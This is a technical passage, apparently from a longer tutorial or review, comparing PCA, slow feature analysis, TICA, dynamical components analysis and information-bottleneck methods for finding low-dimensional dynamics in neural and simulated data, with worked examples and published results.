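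Artificial networks need not obey Dale's law, but symmetric connections would limit what they can do. In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) explain that a standard recurrent network with symmetric connections, constant input and no noise can only move downhill on an energy landscape, so it cannot keep cycling through a sequence of states.

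Non-normality also makes the variances harder to interpret, because a few principal components can dominate even in an untrained network. In *Stationary covariance spectra of discrete-time non-normal random recurrent dynamics*, Zavatone-Veth (2026) studied linear networks with N units, random weights of variance g/N and equal noise. The effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ are the variances of the principal components, approaches (1 − g²)N in large networks. That is 19% of N for g = 0.9 and 2% for g = 0.99, just below the point at which activity becomes unstable.

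### When PCA is the right choice

PCA works well when the dynamics stay within a flat subspace and the goal is to find all of it. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues point out that PCA then recovers the subspace to within numerical accuracy. The motion within the subspace can be curved or chaotic. For example, they trained a 512-unit network to follow the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. The network's activity had only three non-trivial principal components, which reproduced the original trajectory up to a linear transformation and a shift.

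If the activity also varies outside the subspace, PCA still gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the subspace, as long as this variation is Gaussian and equal in all directions. The likelihood then falls as the sum of squared distances from the subspace grows, and PCA minimises this sum. In *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, Tipping and Bishop established a related result for a model in which the coordinates inside the subspace are also random. A method that also assumes particular dynamics inside the subspace has a different likelihood, so its best estimate may differ.

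PCA also has to keep enough components. Suppose that the two original modes, without the added coupling, are spread over 100 units and that each unit has measurement noise of variance 0.5. The first two principal components then have variances of 4.5 and 1.5, and the other 98 have variance 0.5. With enough data, keeping two components recovers both modes, but keeping one still loses the slow mode. The noise also has to be equal across units. If one unit had a noise variance of 2 instead of 0.5, its noise would become the second component, and two-component PCA would lose the slow mode again. Clark and colleagues added structured noise of this kind to a Lorenz system to make PCA fail.

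Variance can also be a good enough guide when these conditions do not hold exactly. Clark and colleagues found that PCA forecast daily temperatures in 30 US cities about as well as their predictive method, but did worse at predicting behaviour from recordings of neurons.

### Checks to run on data

1. List each principal component's variance next to its correlation with its own value one step later, including components well below the cut-off. A discarded component with a high correlation may be a slow mode that PCA has missed. Repeat this at longer lags.
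2. Estimate A = C₁C₀⁻¹ using a generous number of components, then compute the noise covariance Q = C₀ − AC₀Aᵀ. If the noise is equal in all directions, the eigenvalues of Q are similar. In the original two-mode example they are 0.10 and 3.84. Measurement noise inflates them.
3. Compute ‖AAᵀ − AᵀA‖/‖A‖², where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is zero for a normal matrix and at most 1.41. It is 0.91 for the example in which the slow direction feeds the fast one. As Tippett and Chang note, whether dynamics count as normal depends on the units, so use the same units as for PCA.
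4. Divide each unit's activity by its standard deviation, run PCA again and regress the old coordinates on the new ones. An R² well below one means that the choice of units affected the subspace.
5. Forecast the kept coordinates from their own present values, then add the discarded components as predictors. If the error on held-out runs falls clearly, the discarded components contain information that the model needs.

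## Slow feature analysis

Slow feature analysis (SFA) looks for directions along which activity changes slowly, whatever their variance. *Slow feature analysis* (Wiskott and Sejnowski, 2002) presented the method as a way to learn invariances, such as recognising an object wherever it appears in view. As an object moves, each pixel of a video can change abruptly while the object's identity stays the same. Slowly changing functions of the pixels are therefore good candidates for describing what is in the scene.

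### Objective and algorithm

SFA turns the activation vector x(t) into outputs y₁(t), y₂(t) and so on. Each output should have the smallest possible mean squared change per step,

Δ(y) = ⟨(y(t+1) − y(t))²⟩,

subject to three constraints: zero mean, unit variance and no correlation with earlier outputs. Without the variance constraint, a constant output would be the best solution. Without the last constraint, every output would be a copy of the slowest one.

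SFA's output at time t depends only on the input x(t) at that moment, so SFA cannot make a signal slow by averaging it over time. Ruhr University Bochum's *Slow Feature Analysis (SFA)* calls such filtering "a cheap but useless way of achieving slowness".

The linear version has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the states, giving x̃(t) = Wx(t).
2. Compute the differences d(t) = x̃(t+1) − x̃(t) within each run, and their covariance D = ⟨d(t) d(t)ᵀ⟩.
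3. Find the unit-length eigenvectors of D and keep the k with the smallest eigenvalues, w₁, …, w_k.
4. Compute the outputs y_j(t) = w_jᵀ x̃(t).

Whitening makes the problem easy, because every set of orthogonal unit vectors then satisfies the constraints. The eigenvectors of D with the smallest eigenvalues minimise wᵀDw, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared change of the corresponding output.

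In the two-mode example from the previous section, the mean squared changes after whitening are 0.10 for the slow mode and 1.60 for the fast one. SFA therefore ranks the slow mode first, while PCA ranks the fast one first because it has four times the variance. SFA's ranking would stay the same even if the fast mode had 400 times the variance.

### Slowness as autocorrelation

Expanding the square shows what SFA has to do with the lagged covariance. For an output with unit variance,

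Δ(y) = ⟨y(t+1)²⟩ + ⟨y(t)²⟩ − 2⟨y(t+1) y(t)⟩ = 2 − 2r,

where r is the correlation between one step and the next. The slowest output is therefore the one with the highest autocorrelation. If the columns of V are the weights that produce the outputs directly from x(t), the problem becomes, as Clark and colleagues write it,

maximise tr(Vᵀ C₁ˢ V) subject to Vᵀ C₀ V = I,

where C₁ˢ = ½(C₁ + C₁ᵀ) is the symmetrised lagged covariance. Symmetrising changes nothing in the objective, because vᵀC₁v and vᵀC₁ᵀv are the same number. The solutions satisfy the generalised eigenvalue equation C₁ˢv = rC₀v.

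The constraint makes the outputs uncorrelated but does not make the columns of V orthogonal. Vᵀx(t) is therefore not an orthogonal projection, and multiplying the outputs by V does not approximate the activations. The best linear reconstruction is C₀V y(t), and the columns C₀v_j of C₀V are the patterns of activity that accompany each output. A unit can have a large weight in v_j just because it helps cancel noise from other units, so the patterns are a better guide than the weights to where a slow feature appears in the network.

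SFA also recovers the slow direction almost exactly in the non-normal example, where that direction drives the fast one and PCA's first component mixes the two. Solving the generalised eigenvalue equation for that system gives an output proportional to x_slow + 0.02 x_fast.

But SFA selects outputs for slowness rather than predictability. An output that flips sign at every step, with r = −0.95, is as easy to forecast as one with r = 0.95, yet SFA ranks it last. Symmetrising C₁ also removes the part that distinguishes a rotation from a decay. The next section compares SFA on this point with methods based on predictive information.

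### Nonlinear features

Wiskott and Sejnowski's full method first expands the inputs, typically by adding their squares and pairwise products, and then runs linear SFA on the expanded set. With this expansion, it finds the slowest quadratic polynomial of the inputs. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum, a point swings quickly along a parabola while the parabola moves slowly up and down. The point's coordinates satisfy x₂ = x₁² + s(t), where s(t) is the slow signal. No linear combination of x₁ and x₂ isolates s(t), but the expanded set includes x₁², so linear SFA can recover s(t) as x₂ − x₁².

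For n inputs, the expansion has n + n(n+1)/2 terms, which is 860 for 40 inputs and 296,064 for the 768 activations of GPT-2 small. To keep the expansion manageable, researchers usually reduce the inputs with PCA first, so variance again determines what SFA can find. Wiskott and Sejnowski instead proposed a hierarchy in which each SFA module processes the outputs of earlier ones.

Another extension feeds SFA windows of consecutive values, as Konen (2009), in *On the numeric stability of the SFA implementation sfa-tk*, did to recover a hidden parameter. Konen generated 6,000 values from the logistic map, a simple nonlinear rule for computing each number from the one before, while one of its parameters followed a slow sine wave. Given windows of four values and their pairwise products, SFA's slowest output closely followed the sine wave. (Windows do let SFA average over time, so a long window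 can make even noise look fairly slow.)

### The same problem in other fields

Maximum autocorrelation factors, a method from remote sensing, maximise the same ratio vᵀC₁ˢv / vᵀC₀v, usually with neighbouring pixels instead of neighbouring time steps. Researchers who simulate molecules use time-lagged independent component analysis (TICA), which maximises the autocorrelation at a chosen lag τ. *Collective variable discovery in the age of machine learning* (2021) credits Wiskott and co-workers with showing that TICA with a lag of one step is formally equivalent to SFA. The idea is older than both names. *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?* (2024) traces the version with longer lags to 1994 work on separating mixed signals.

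TICA has a firmer theoretical basis when the dynamics are reversible, meaning that a recording played backwards has the same statistics as one played forwards. Molecules in thermal equilibrium behave like this. C₁ is then symmetric apart from sampling error, and the system has a set of uncorrelated modes, generally nonlinear functions of the state, whose autocorrelations decay as exp(−τ/t_i). Any output with zero mean and unit variance is a combination of these modes with squared weights c_i² that add up to one, so its autocorrelation is

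r(τ) = Σ c_i² exp(−τ/t_i).

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the value for the slowest mode, and it equals that value only if the output is the slowest mode. Maximising autocorrelation therefore brings the output as close to the slowest mode as the inputs allow. Perez-Hernandez, Paul and colleagues used this argument to justify TICA in *Identification of slow molecular order parameters for Markov model construction* (2013). The bound also means that the decay time computed from r(τ) is too short, unless sampling error inflates it.

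The bound fails for irreversible dynamics. In the non-normal example, the slowest output has an autocorrelation of 0.951, slightly above the largest eigenvalue of A, 0.95. Short runs that all start in a similar state also cause a problem, because symmetrising treats each transition as if its reverse were equally common. *Data-driven model reduction and transfer operator approximation* (2017) warns that this can strongly bias the estimates when the process is non-stationary or the data are far from equilibrium. Both conditions are common in neural networks, which process input in one direction and often start every run from the same state.

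### Small motions that take the longest

Perez-Hernandez and colleagues compared PCA and TICA on simulations of two peptides (short chains of amino acids). They projected the simulated structures onto a few components, clustered the results and estimated the probabilities of moving between clusters. These probabilities form the transition matrix of a Markov model, and its eigenvalues give the molecule's relaxation times. Since such a model tends to underestimate the slowest time, a longer estimate suggests that the projection has kept more of the slow motion.

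The first peptide, MR121-GSGSW, has a dye attached to one end. Its largest motion is the dye separating from tryptophan, an amino acid with a flat ring structure. But open structures are rare, so this motion is fairly fast. The slowest process is a much smaller rearrangement in which the dye and tryptophan swap their stacking order. Earlier work had put its relaxation time at 20 to 30 nanoseconds (ns).

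The second peptide, KID, has 30 amino acids and no stable folded shape, so it makes many large, fast movements. Perez-Hernandez and colleagues ran 7,706 simulations of 24 ns each and described every structure by the distances between its amino acids.

| Space used for clustering | Slowest time, MR121-GSGSW | Slowest time, KID |
|---|---|---|
| Whole structure, no projection | 25 ns | about 170 ns, not converged |
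| 1 principal component | process not found | under 20 ns |
| 10 principal components | slightly underestimated | under 50 ns |
| 1 TICA component | 20–25 ns | over 200 ns, not converged |
| 10 TICA components | 27 ns | about 220 ns |

For KID, ten principal components gave a worse estimate than no projection, because they kept the large movements and lost a slow hinge-like opening and closing. One TICA component was enough to detect a process with a timescale of more than 200 ns, and with ten the estimate settled at about 220 ns.

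The MR121-GSGSW result is better supported, since both the earlier estimate and the model without a projection agree with it. The KID estimate is about nine times as long as any single simulation and has no reference value to check it against. TICA also selects for high autocorrelation in the same simulations used to estimate the relaxation times, so sampling error could have lengthened the KID estimate.

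The choice of inputs also matters, because no subspace can recover a slow variable that the measurements do not contain. In the experiment, clustering could not resolve the slowest processes when the only inputs were the 66 distances within MR121-GSGSW, because these distances are similar whether the tryptophan is above or below the dye. Adding the tryptophan's position and orientation solved the problem.

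### Slow features that come from too little data

Ignoring variance is also SFA's main statistical weakness, because whitening magnifies directions that contain only measurement noise. This would be harmless with unlimited data, since noise that is independent across time steps has no autocorrelation. But when data are limited, SFA searches all combinations of units and finds one in which the noise happens to change slowly.

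Random-matrix theory shows how large the effect is. Suppose that n units produce nothing but independent Gaussian noise for T steps. If n and T are large, the highest autocorrelation that SFA can find approaches

r_max = √(c(2 − c)), where c = n/T.

For white noise in 768 units over 1,000 steps, the slowest feature has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.97, which matches that of a feature with a decay time of 36 steps. With 10,000 steps, it falls to 0.38. Once there are as many units as steps, some combination of units can match almost any time course, however slow. All these features would have autocorrelations close to zero on new data, so evaluating them on held-out runs shows that their slowness is spurious.

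The usual remedy is to run PCA first and discard the smallest components. Keeping 40 of the 768 components would reduce the spurious autocorrelation over 1,000 steps from 0.97 to 0.28. But a strict cut can remove a slow feature that has little variance, which is the problem SFA is meant to solve. Discarding only the components that are indistinguishable from noise is safer than keeping a fixed share of the variance.

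Regularisation is a more gradual alternative that replaces C₀ in the constraint with C₀ + εI. This multiplies the score of a principal component with variance v by v/(v + ε). With ε = 0.1, the slow mode in the two-mode example still scores 0.86, while a spurious feature with an autocorrelation of 0.97 and a variance of 0.001 scores only 0.01. But if ε is very large, the score depends on variance as well as slowness, and a fast direction with enough variance ranks first. Held-out runs can help choose ε.

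Directions with exactly zero variance cause a numerical failure instead. Konen found it in sfa-tk, a widely available implementation that solves the generalised eigenvalue equation directly. With windows of eight values, the expansion had 44 terms, but many were redundant, so C₀ was singular. The output's variance was about 10⁻⁷ instead of 1, and it scored 388 on a measure of speed, compared with 11.8 for the true parameter. Konen's revised algorithm, which drops directions with almost no variance before whitening, kept 17 of the 44 and scored 11.8. Adding a little noise to the data also worked, but the noise alters the signal and its strength needs tuning. Konen expects the failure to be rare in noisy natural data, but C₀ is always singular when there are fewer states than units, as is common with neural networks.

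### Slow features that come from drift

More data per run does not help if the whole trajectory drifts. In *Time-Lagged Independent Component Analysis of Random Walks and Protein Dynamics*, Schultze and Grubmüller (2021) found that TICA turns random walks into cosines, as PCA does (described in an earlier section). They simulated walks of 1,000 steps in 50 dimensions. At short lags, the first output followed half a cycle of a cosine and the second a full cycle, as with PCA. At lags above roughly 100 steps, faster waves abruptly replaced these curves. A small change in how they symmetrised the equation turned the short-lag cosines into sine waves of twice the frequency.

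Schultze and Grubmüller then applied TICA to two protein simulations, each one microsecond long. The outputs for a protein of 330 amino acids closely resembled those of a 40-dimensional random walk, but the outputs for a protein segment of 34 amino acids did not. The resemblance included apparent clusters, which a researcher might take for stable shapes. They chose 40 dimensions because it gave a good match, and two proteins are too few to establish a rule about size. Still, because a random walk also produces clusters, clusters in slow features are not evidence of distinct states. Varying the lag offers a check, because the outputs of a random walk change abruptly at particular lags.

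### Slow features that are real but irrelevant

Some slow features are real but unrelated to the computation of interest. Suppose activity along one direction rises steadily over a run of 100 steps, perhaps because it encodes position in the sequence. After whitening, its mean squared change is about 12/100² = 0.0012, compared with 0.10 for the slow mode. SFA will rank this direction first even if its original variance was tiny.

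A feature might be constant within each run but differ between runs, like the background of a video or the subject of a text. Its mean squared change is zero, so SFA ranks it ahead of every feature that changes during the run. Several such features can fill all k dimensions of the subspace.

The training data determine what SFA learns. Wiskott and Sejnowski trained the same hierarchical network to ignore an object's position, size, rotation or contrast by changing only the training input. Performance fell when the network had to learn several invariances at once.

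Some known nuisances are simple to correct. Subtracting each run's own mean removes constant backgrounds, and subtracting the average over runs at each step removes anything that follows the same course in every run. Both corrections can also remove useful features. For example, a network that holds a task instruction in memory throughout a run needs that constant feature for its computation. It is often better to compute more slow features than needed and then test which of them help predict the network's output or its other activity.

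Nonlinear methods can have the same problem. A joint-embedding predictor is a neural network that learns to predict the embedding, or internal vector, of the next observation from that of the current one. Designers often add a loss term that keeps the variance of the embeddings high, so that the network doesn't give every observation the same embedding. An embedding that encodes only a fixed background can satisfy both requirements, because it varies between videos and is perfectly predictable within each. Adding a task for which the background is useless, such as inferring which action an agent took between two observations, would favor embeddings that encode what moves.

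Sometimes the slow drift is what the researcher wants to find. In *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process using statistical feature-based slow feature analysis*, Owens, Fulcher and Tamaki (2026) look for hidden parameters that gradually change how a system behaves. They compute 24 statistics of each measured variable in sliding windows and apply SFA to the results. PCA is a poor choice here because many of the statistics are correlated by construction, so its leading components can reflect the choice of statistics instead of the hidden parameter. Their method outperformed four others on a range of simulated chaotic systems, and in recordings of sleeping people its output closely tracked the depth of sleep. The same output would be unwanted in a study of faster brain activity during sleep.

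## Dynamical components analysis

Slow feature analysis scores each output by how far it moves in one step, so it misses activity that moves quickly but predictably. Dynamical components analysis (DCA), which Clark and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead selects the subspace in which knowing the recent past most reduces uncertainty about the near future.

### Predictive information

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty about a random quantity. Let H(T) be the entropy of a window of T consecutive states. The mutual information between a past window and the future window that follows it is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of both together. If the process is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, every window of length T has the same entropy. The past and future windows together form one window of length 2T, so the predictive information is

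I_T = 2H(T) − H(2T).

White noise has zero predictive information, however large its variance. Its steps are independent, so their entropies add up, and a window twice as long has exactly twice the entropy. If the steps depend on each other, H(2T) falls below 2H(T), and the difference is the predictive information.

### The Gaussian objective and the algorithm

Estimating the entropy of long, high-dimensional windows takes a great deal of data, and many estimators have no gradient for an optimiser to follow. Clark and colleagues avoid both problems by treating the data as Gaussian. Let Y be the projected activity y(t) = Vᵀx(t) in d dimensions, and let Σ_T(Y) be the covariance matrix of a whole window of T projected states. The entropy of the window is then

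H(T) = ½ log[(2πe)^(dT) |Σ_T(Y)|],

where the bars denote the determinant. The constants cancel in 2H(T) − H(2T), leaving

I_T = log|Σ_T(Y)| − ½ log|Σ_2T(Y)|.

The blocks of these matrices are the projected covariances VᵀC_jV and their transposes, where C_j is the covariance at lag j. The algorithm therefore needs nothing from the data except the lagged covariances:

1. Compute the 2T matrices C₀, C₁, …, C_(2T−1).
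2. Choose a random starting projection V with d columns.
3. Project the covariances, assemble Σ_T(Y) and Σ_2T(Y), and compute I_T and its gradient with respect to V.
4. Update V with a standard gradient-based optimiser, adding a penalty that keeps its columns close to orthonormal.
5. Repeat from several starting points, typically five, and keep the best result.

The penalty does not restrict the solution. Any invertible mixing of the columns of V leaves the predictive information unchanged, so we can always make them orthonormal afterwards.

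After step 1, the computation needed for optimisation no longer depends on the amount of data. With n units, each evaluation takes on the order of Tn²d + Tnd² + T³d³ operations. The first term comes from projecting the covariances and the last from computing the determinants. Ignoring constant factors, the determinant term is the largest when T exceeds n/d, which is about 77 steps for ten directions in GPT-2 small.

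Clark and colleagues also give a faster version for long windows, which computes the information from the signal's frequency spectrum. This version finds only one direction at a time, so getting a subspace means finding a direction, removing it from the data and searching again.

### A predictable rotation

A four-dimensional example shows how DCA differs from slow feature analysis. All four directions have variance one. In one plane, activity rotates by 60° and is scaled by 0.95 at each step, while fresh noise keeps the variance constant. The other two directions are independent of the plane and of each other, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with its own next value. We want to keep two directions.

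Within the plane, the lagged covariance is 0.95 times a rotation matrix:

C₁ = [0.475, −0.823; 0.823, 0.475].

Slow feature analysis uses only the diagonal of C₁, because symmetrising the matrix cancels the two off-diagonal entries. Every direction in the plane therefore has an autocorrelation of 0.95 cos 60° = 0.475, so slow feature analysis keeps the other pair of directions, whose autocorrelation is 0.6.

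DCA also uses the off-diagonal entries, which describe how each coordinate predicts the other. For windows of one step, the predictive information is

I₁ = −½ Σ log(1 − r_i²),

a formula that Tegmark (2019), in *Latent Representations of Dynamical Systems*, derives from canonical correlation analysis. The r_i are the canonical correlations, which here are the singular values of the whitened C₁. Both are 0.95 in the rotating plane, since rotating a vector does not change its length. That gives 2.33 nats, compared with 0.45 for the slower pair, so DCA keeps the rotation.

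| Predictive information (nats) | Rotating plane | Slower pair |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, T = 1 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| One direction, T = 2 | 1.60 | 0.22 |
| Both directions, T = 1 | 2.33 | 0.45 |

The table also shows why DCA returns a subspace instead of a ranked list of directions. With T = 1, each direction in the rotating plane carries only 0.13 nats alone, but the two together carry 2.33. The best single direction belongs to the slower pair and lies outside the best plane. A search for one direction at a time would pick both slower directions and miss the rotation. The frequency-based version has this weakness, and Clark and colleagues warn that it may not reach even a local optimum of the full objective.

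If a process is reversible and no direction has a negative autocorrelation, DCA with T = 1 finds the same subspace as slow feature analysis. Negative autocorrelations matter because predictive information depends on r², so DCA does not penalise an output for flipping sign at every step.

### The window length

A longer window can capture dynamics that a single step misses. In the rotation example, a single value of one coordinate does not show which way the point is moving, but two successive values nearly do. Increasing T from 1 to 2 therefore raises the information in one rotating direction from 0.13 to 1.60 nats, well above the 0.22 nats in a slower direction. The slower directions gain nothing because their older values add no information once the latest one is known.

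The same thing happened in recordings from a monkey's motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement. When Clark and colleagues looked for a single direction, T = 1 gave the one with the highest one-step autocorrelation. T = 20 gave one with a lower one-step autocorrelation but stronger oscillations over longer periods.

The window length also affects which model to fit afterwards. DCA does not produce a model of the dynamics, so the researcher still has to fit one in the subspace. If DCA needed two past values to find a direction, a model that uses only the present value will forecast it badly. Longer windows also require more data, since Σ_2T(Y) has 2Td rows and columns.

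The best window length depends on the data. Meng, Luo and Bouchard (2022), in *Compressed Predictive Information Coding*, tried windows of three to six steps on two neural datasets. Three steps gave the best predictions of behaviour for motor cortex, and five did for the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation.

### Experiments

Clark and colleagues first tested DCA on a Lorenz system, whose three variables they embedded in 30 dimensions. They added noise that was independent from step to step but concentrated in about seven directions. When the noise was strong, PCA mostly found the noise, while DCA still recovered the Lorenz trajectory.

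Meng and colleagues later repeated this test at ten noise levels. They defined the signal-to-noise ratio as the variance of the signal's first principal component divided by the variance of the noise's first principal component. DCA still recovered the trajectory with an R² of 0.95 at a ratio of 0.06, where the noise component had about 17 times the variance of the signal component. Its R² fell abruptly to 0.49 at a ratio of 0.036.

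Clark and colleagues then tested the methods on four real datasets. They projected the data with each method, fitted a linear regression from three consecutive projected states to a target variable, and tested it on held-out data. For the neural recordings, they predicted the position of a cursor that a monkey moved and the location of a rat chasing rewards. For the other two datasets, they forecast the original measurements, which were daily temperatures over several years and 12 motion-sensor readings from a person.

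They also compared the subspaces directly. They ordered the directions in the DCA subspace by variance and correlated the activity along the first three with the first three principal components.

| Data | DCA compared with PCA | Rank correlations with principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex, 109 neurons | Better | 0.98, 0.76, 0.30 |
| Hippocampus, 55 neurons | Better | 0.42, 0.15, 0.12 |
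| Temperature, 30 cities | Similar | 1.00, 0.93, 0.78 |
| Motion sensors, 12 readings | Better with the fewest dimensions | 0.89, 0.88, −0.11 |

DCA and PCA found almost the same components in the temperature data, which explains why they forecast equally well. In the hippocampal data, they found largely different ones. In the motor cortex data, DCA predicted the cursor better even though its first component nearly matched PCA's, so similar leading components do not guarantee equally good predictions.

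DCA also outperformed slow feature analysis on all four datasets. The margin often widened as the window grew, which suggests that the data contained dependencies longer than one step.

PCA has an advantage when the task is to forecast the full neural activity instead of behaviour. Clark and colleagues expect it to do better at short lags because it retains the most variance and the error is measured over all neurons. At longer lags, DCA, PCA and slow feature analysis all forecast neural activity poorly.

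### How much DCA gains

In the published conference reviews, one reviewer called the gains in prediction modest and wrote that DCA seemed to struggle to beat PCA in most cases. The reviewer also asked for comparisons with models that describe the dynamics explicitly and for an attempt to interpret the components.

In their NeurIPS response, Clark and colleagues argued that readers should compare the gains with the methods' raw scores, which were also low because the tasks were hard and the predictor was linear. In Meng and colleagues' results, for example, DCA's R² five steps ahead was 0.25 in motor cortex and 0.15 in the hippocampus. A small absolute gain can be a sizeable relative one at that level, but most of the variation in behaviour remains unexplained with or without it.

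Clark and colleagues agreed that DCA is not inherently better than PCA. A researcher who wants to study all the variability that neurons share, including structured noise, should use a method based on variance. They also defended DCA's lack of an explicit model, because a method that assumes linear dynamics tends to select components that look linear.

The final paper included the comparisons the reviewer had asked for. The Kalman filter, which infers the current state from all observations so far using a linear model, predicted behaviour from the neural recordings better than DCA, especially with many dimensions and short lags. DCA generally forecast better on the temperature and motion data. The comparison is uneven because DCA computes each projected state from one observation, while the Kalman filter combines many. Still, on this evidence, someone who only wants to decode behaviour has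 little reason to choose DCA over the filter.

### Stationarity, Gaussian data and local optima

Predictive information is only well defined for stationary processes, and drift can dominate it. In the previous section's example, the Gaussian formula gives 3.4 nats for the direction that rises steadily over a run of 100 steps, more than it gives for the entire rotating plane. DCA therefore tends to pick out trends, as slow feature analysis does. Clark and colleagues removed slow drift from the motor cortex data by subtracting a 30-second moving average, and they suggest dividing other non-stationary data into shorter segments. Segmenting helps little across the layers of an ordinary transformer, because the update rule changes at every step.

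The Gaussian approximation detects only linear relationships between past and future. For example, if noise comes in bursts, its past predicts its size but not its sign. The correlation between steps is then zero, so the Gaussian estimate is also zero, even though the true predictive information is positive.

DCA can still work if the subspace that maximises the Gaussian estimate also has nearly the highest true information. To check this, Clark and colleagues compared the Gaussian estimate with one that does not assume a Gaussian distribution. For single directions in the noise-free Lorenz system, the two estimates were positively correlated, but a higher Gaussian estimate did not always mean more information. For single directions in the noisy 30-dimensional version, the estimates agreed closely. Running DCA on that version increased both estimates, for one direction and for three. These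 results are encouraging, but they cover only one synthetic system.

Noise-free data, which artificial networks can produce, cause a different problem. If the past determines the future exactly, Σ_2T(Y) can have a determinant of zero, which makes the information infinite. Smooth signals can have very high scores even when the past doesn't fully determine the future. Clark and colleagues derive formulas for the information in two Gaussian signals whose correlations at lag k are exp(−k/τ) and exp(−k²/τ²). For τ = 10 and long windows, the formulas give about 0.85 nats for the first signal and 1,500 nats for the second, which is much smoother. Slight measurement noise would remove most of that difference.

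When the covariance matrix was not positive definite, Clark and colleagues added a small constant to the variances so that the matrix's smallest eigenvalue was 10⁻⁶. In a network without noise, the size of this constant could determine which subspace the method selects, so it is worth trying several values.

DCA's objective can have several local optima, whereas PCA and slow feature analysis have exact solutions. Running DCA from several starting points helps, but does not guarantee finding the best subspace. If different runs reach similar scores with different subspaces, the data do not clearly determine which one is best.

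### Predictive and predictable features

DCA uses the same projection for the past and the future. Tegmark argues that this can waste information, because the features that best predict the future may differ from those that are easiest to predict from the past. He gives the example of an orange resting on a table beside a pencil balanced on its tip. The orange will stay where it is, so its position helps predict the future. The pencil will soon fall in an unpredictable direction, but its present state shows that it was balanced a moment ago.

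Something similar happens when one direction in a network drives another. Suppose x₁ is white noise and x₂ copies it one step later with a correlation of 0.95. The predictive feature is x₁ and the predictable feature is x₂. Separate projections for the two features capture 1.16 nats with one direction per window. The best shared direction, halfway between them, captures only 0.13 nats. Keeping both directions recovers all 1.16 nats, so sharing a projection at most doubles the number of dimensions needed.

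Tegmark tested the idea on ten coupled oscillators with friction and random noise, predicting their positions and momenta ten steps ahead. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds a separate projection for each of the two times, captured much more information than PCA. It also did better than using its earlier-time projection for both times. Tegmark conjectured that a single projection is optimal only for time-reversible processes, which would exclude text, speech and music.

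Clark and colleagues replied that Tegmark had not tested the best shared projection. They repeated the oscillator experiment with DCA and added their noisy Lorenz system. In both cases, one DCA projection captured almost as much information as the pair from canonical correlation analysis. Using one projection instead of two can therefore lose little information, although it loses much more in the copying example.

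Using the same projection for inputs and outputs lets a model forecast a trajectory several steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. With separate projections, the predicted state is in different coordinates from the input, so the model cannot use it directly for the next step.

### The past-future information bottleneck

The past-future information bottleneck compresses only the past. It looks for a summary Y of the past window that minimises

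I(X_past; Y) − β I(Y; X_future),

where I is mutual information and β sets the value of information about the future relative to the cost of retaining information about the past.

For Gaussian data, the solution keeps the predictive features from canonical correlation analysis, and β determines how many. Keeping a very small amount of a feature with canonical correlation r gives r² units of information about the future for each unit about the past, so the feature is worth including only if β exceeds 1/r². In the rotation example, with windows of one step, the rotating plane is included once β exceeds 1.11, and the slower pair once β exceeds 2.78. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the method as giving an optimal number of state dimensions for each β. Researchers therefore choose β instead of setting the number of dimensions directly.

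Clark and colleagues show that, with one-step windows, the bottleneck gives the same features as DCA and slow feature analysis if the process is reversible. For irreversible processes, the three generally differ. Playing the data backwards swaps the bottleneck's predictive and predictable features, which changes its solution, but it doesn't change the solutions of the other two methods.

A good summary of the past may not be the state of a dynamical system. Chung and Tiomkin (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck*, study linear systems, taking the past to be inputs and the future to be outputs. In these systems, an input's effect on an output depends only on the delay between them, so an input two steps ago must affect the output one step ahead just as an input one step ago affects the output two steps ahead. The standard solution ignores this constraint, so in general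 no linear system of any size could produce it. Chung and Tiomkin consider only solutions that satisfy the constraint, and report better state estimation and control in simulations.

The information bottleneck also applies to nonlinear systems. *Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck* (2022) uses neural networks to find which measurements of a double pendulum's present state are most informative about its future at different forecast horizons.

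### Nonlinear successors

DCA's linear projection cannot undo a nonlinear distortion of the activity. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning for Sequence Data with Deep Autoencoding Predictive Components*, replaced the projection with a recurrent neural network and kept the Gaussian objective. They found that maximising predictive information alone was no longer enough, because a flexible encoder can make its output easy to predict by discarding the input's structure. In the extreme, a recurrent encoder could ignore its input and generate a regular oscillation.

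To prevent this, they hid parts of the input and trained the model to reconstruct them from the encoder's output. They tested the method on a Lorenz system after passing it through a random neural network and adding noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, DCA recovered the original trajectory with an R² of 0.15. The recurrent encoder reached 0.60 with predictive information alone, 0.89 with reconstruction alone and 0.94 with both.

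The combination also worked best on the kinds of data that Clark and colleagues used. The scores below are R² for predictions five steps ahead.

| Data | Predictive information only | Masked reconstruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.698 | 0.705 | 0.724 |
| Hippocampus | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.304 |
| Motor cortex | 0.239 | 0.352 | 0.519 |

The combined method outperformed PCA, slow feature analysis and DCA on all three datasets. Part of this advantage may come from memory, since the recurrent encoder's output at each step can depend on all earlier observations. In speech recognition, a version with further refinements reduced the word error rate from 5.11% to 4.70%, while reconstruction alone gave 5.02%.

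Meng and colleagues kept the linear projection but dropped the Gaussian assumption. Their method, compressed predictive information coding, adds noise to each projected state and penalises the information it retains about the original activity. The method estimates predictive information with a neural network that learns to distinguish the true future of each past window from the futures of other windows. Its R² for predicting behaviour was 6 to 8% higher than DCA's, for example 0.268 against 0.251 in motor cortex. Without the added noise, it did no better than DCA in the hippocampus.

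The Lorenz results suggest that this approach is also prone to local optima. Without added noise, the method's R² was 0.92 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.036, fell to 0.47 at 0.06, and returned to 0.92 at 0.1. Less noise in the data should not make recovery harder, so the optimiser probably got stuck in a poor local optimum at 0.06.

In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional experimental data*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) made both the projection and the estimate nonlinear. They applied one encoder to past and future windows of video, then trained a second network to predict the small change from the past encoding to the future one. The videos showed a swinging pendulum in frames of 784 pixels. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, so the correct number of dimensions is two.

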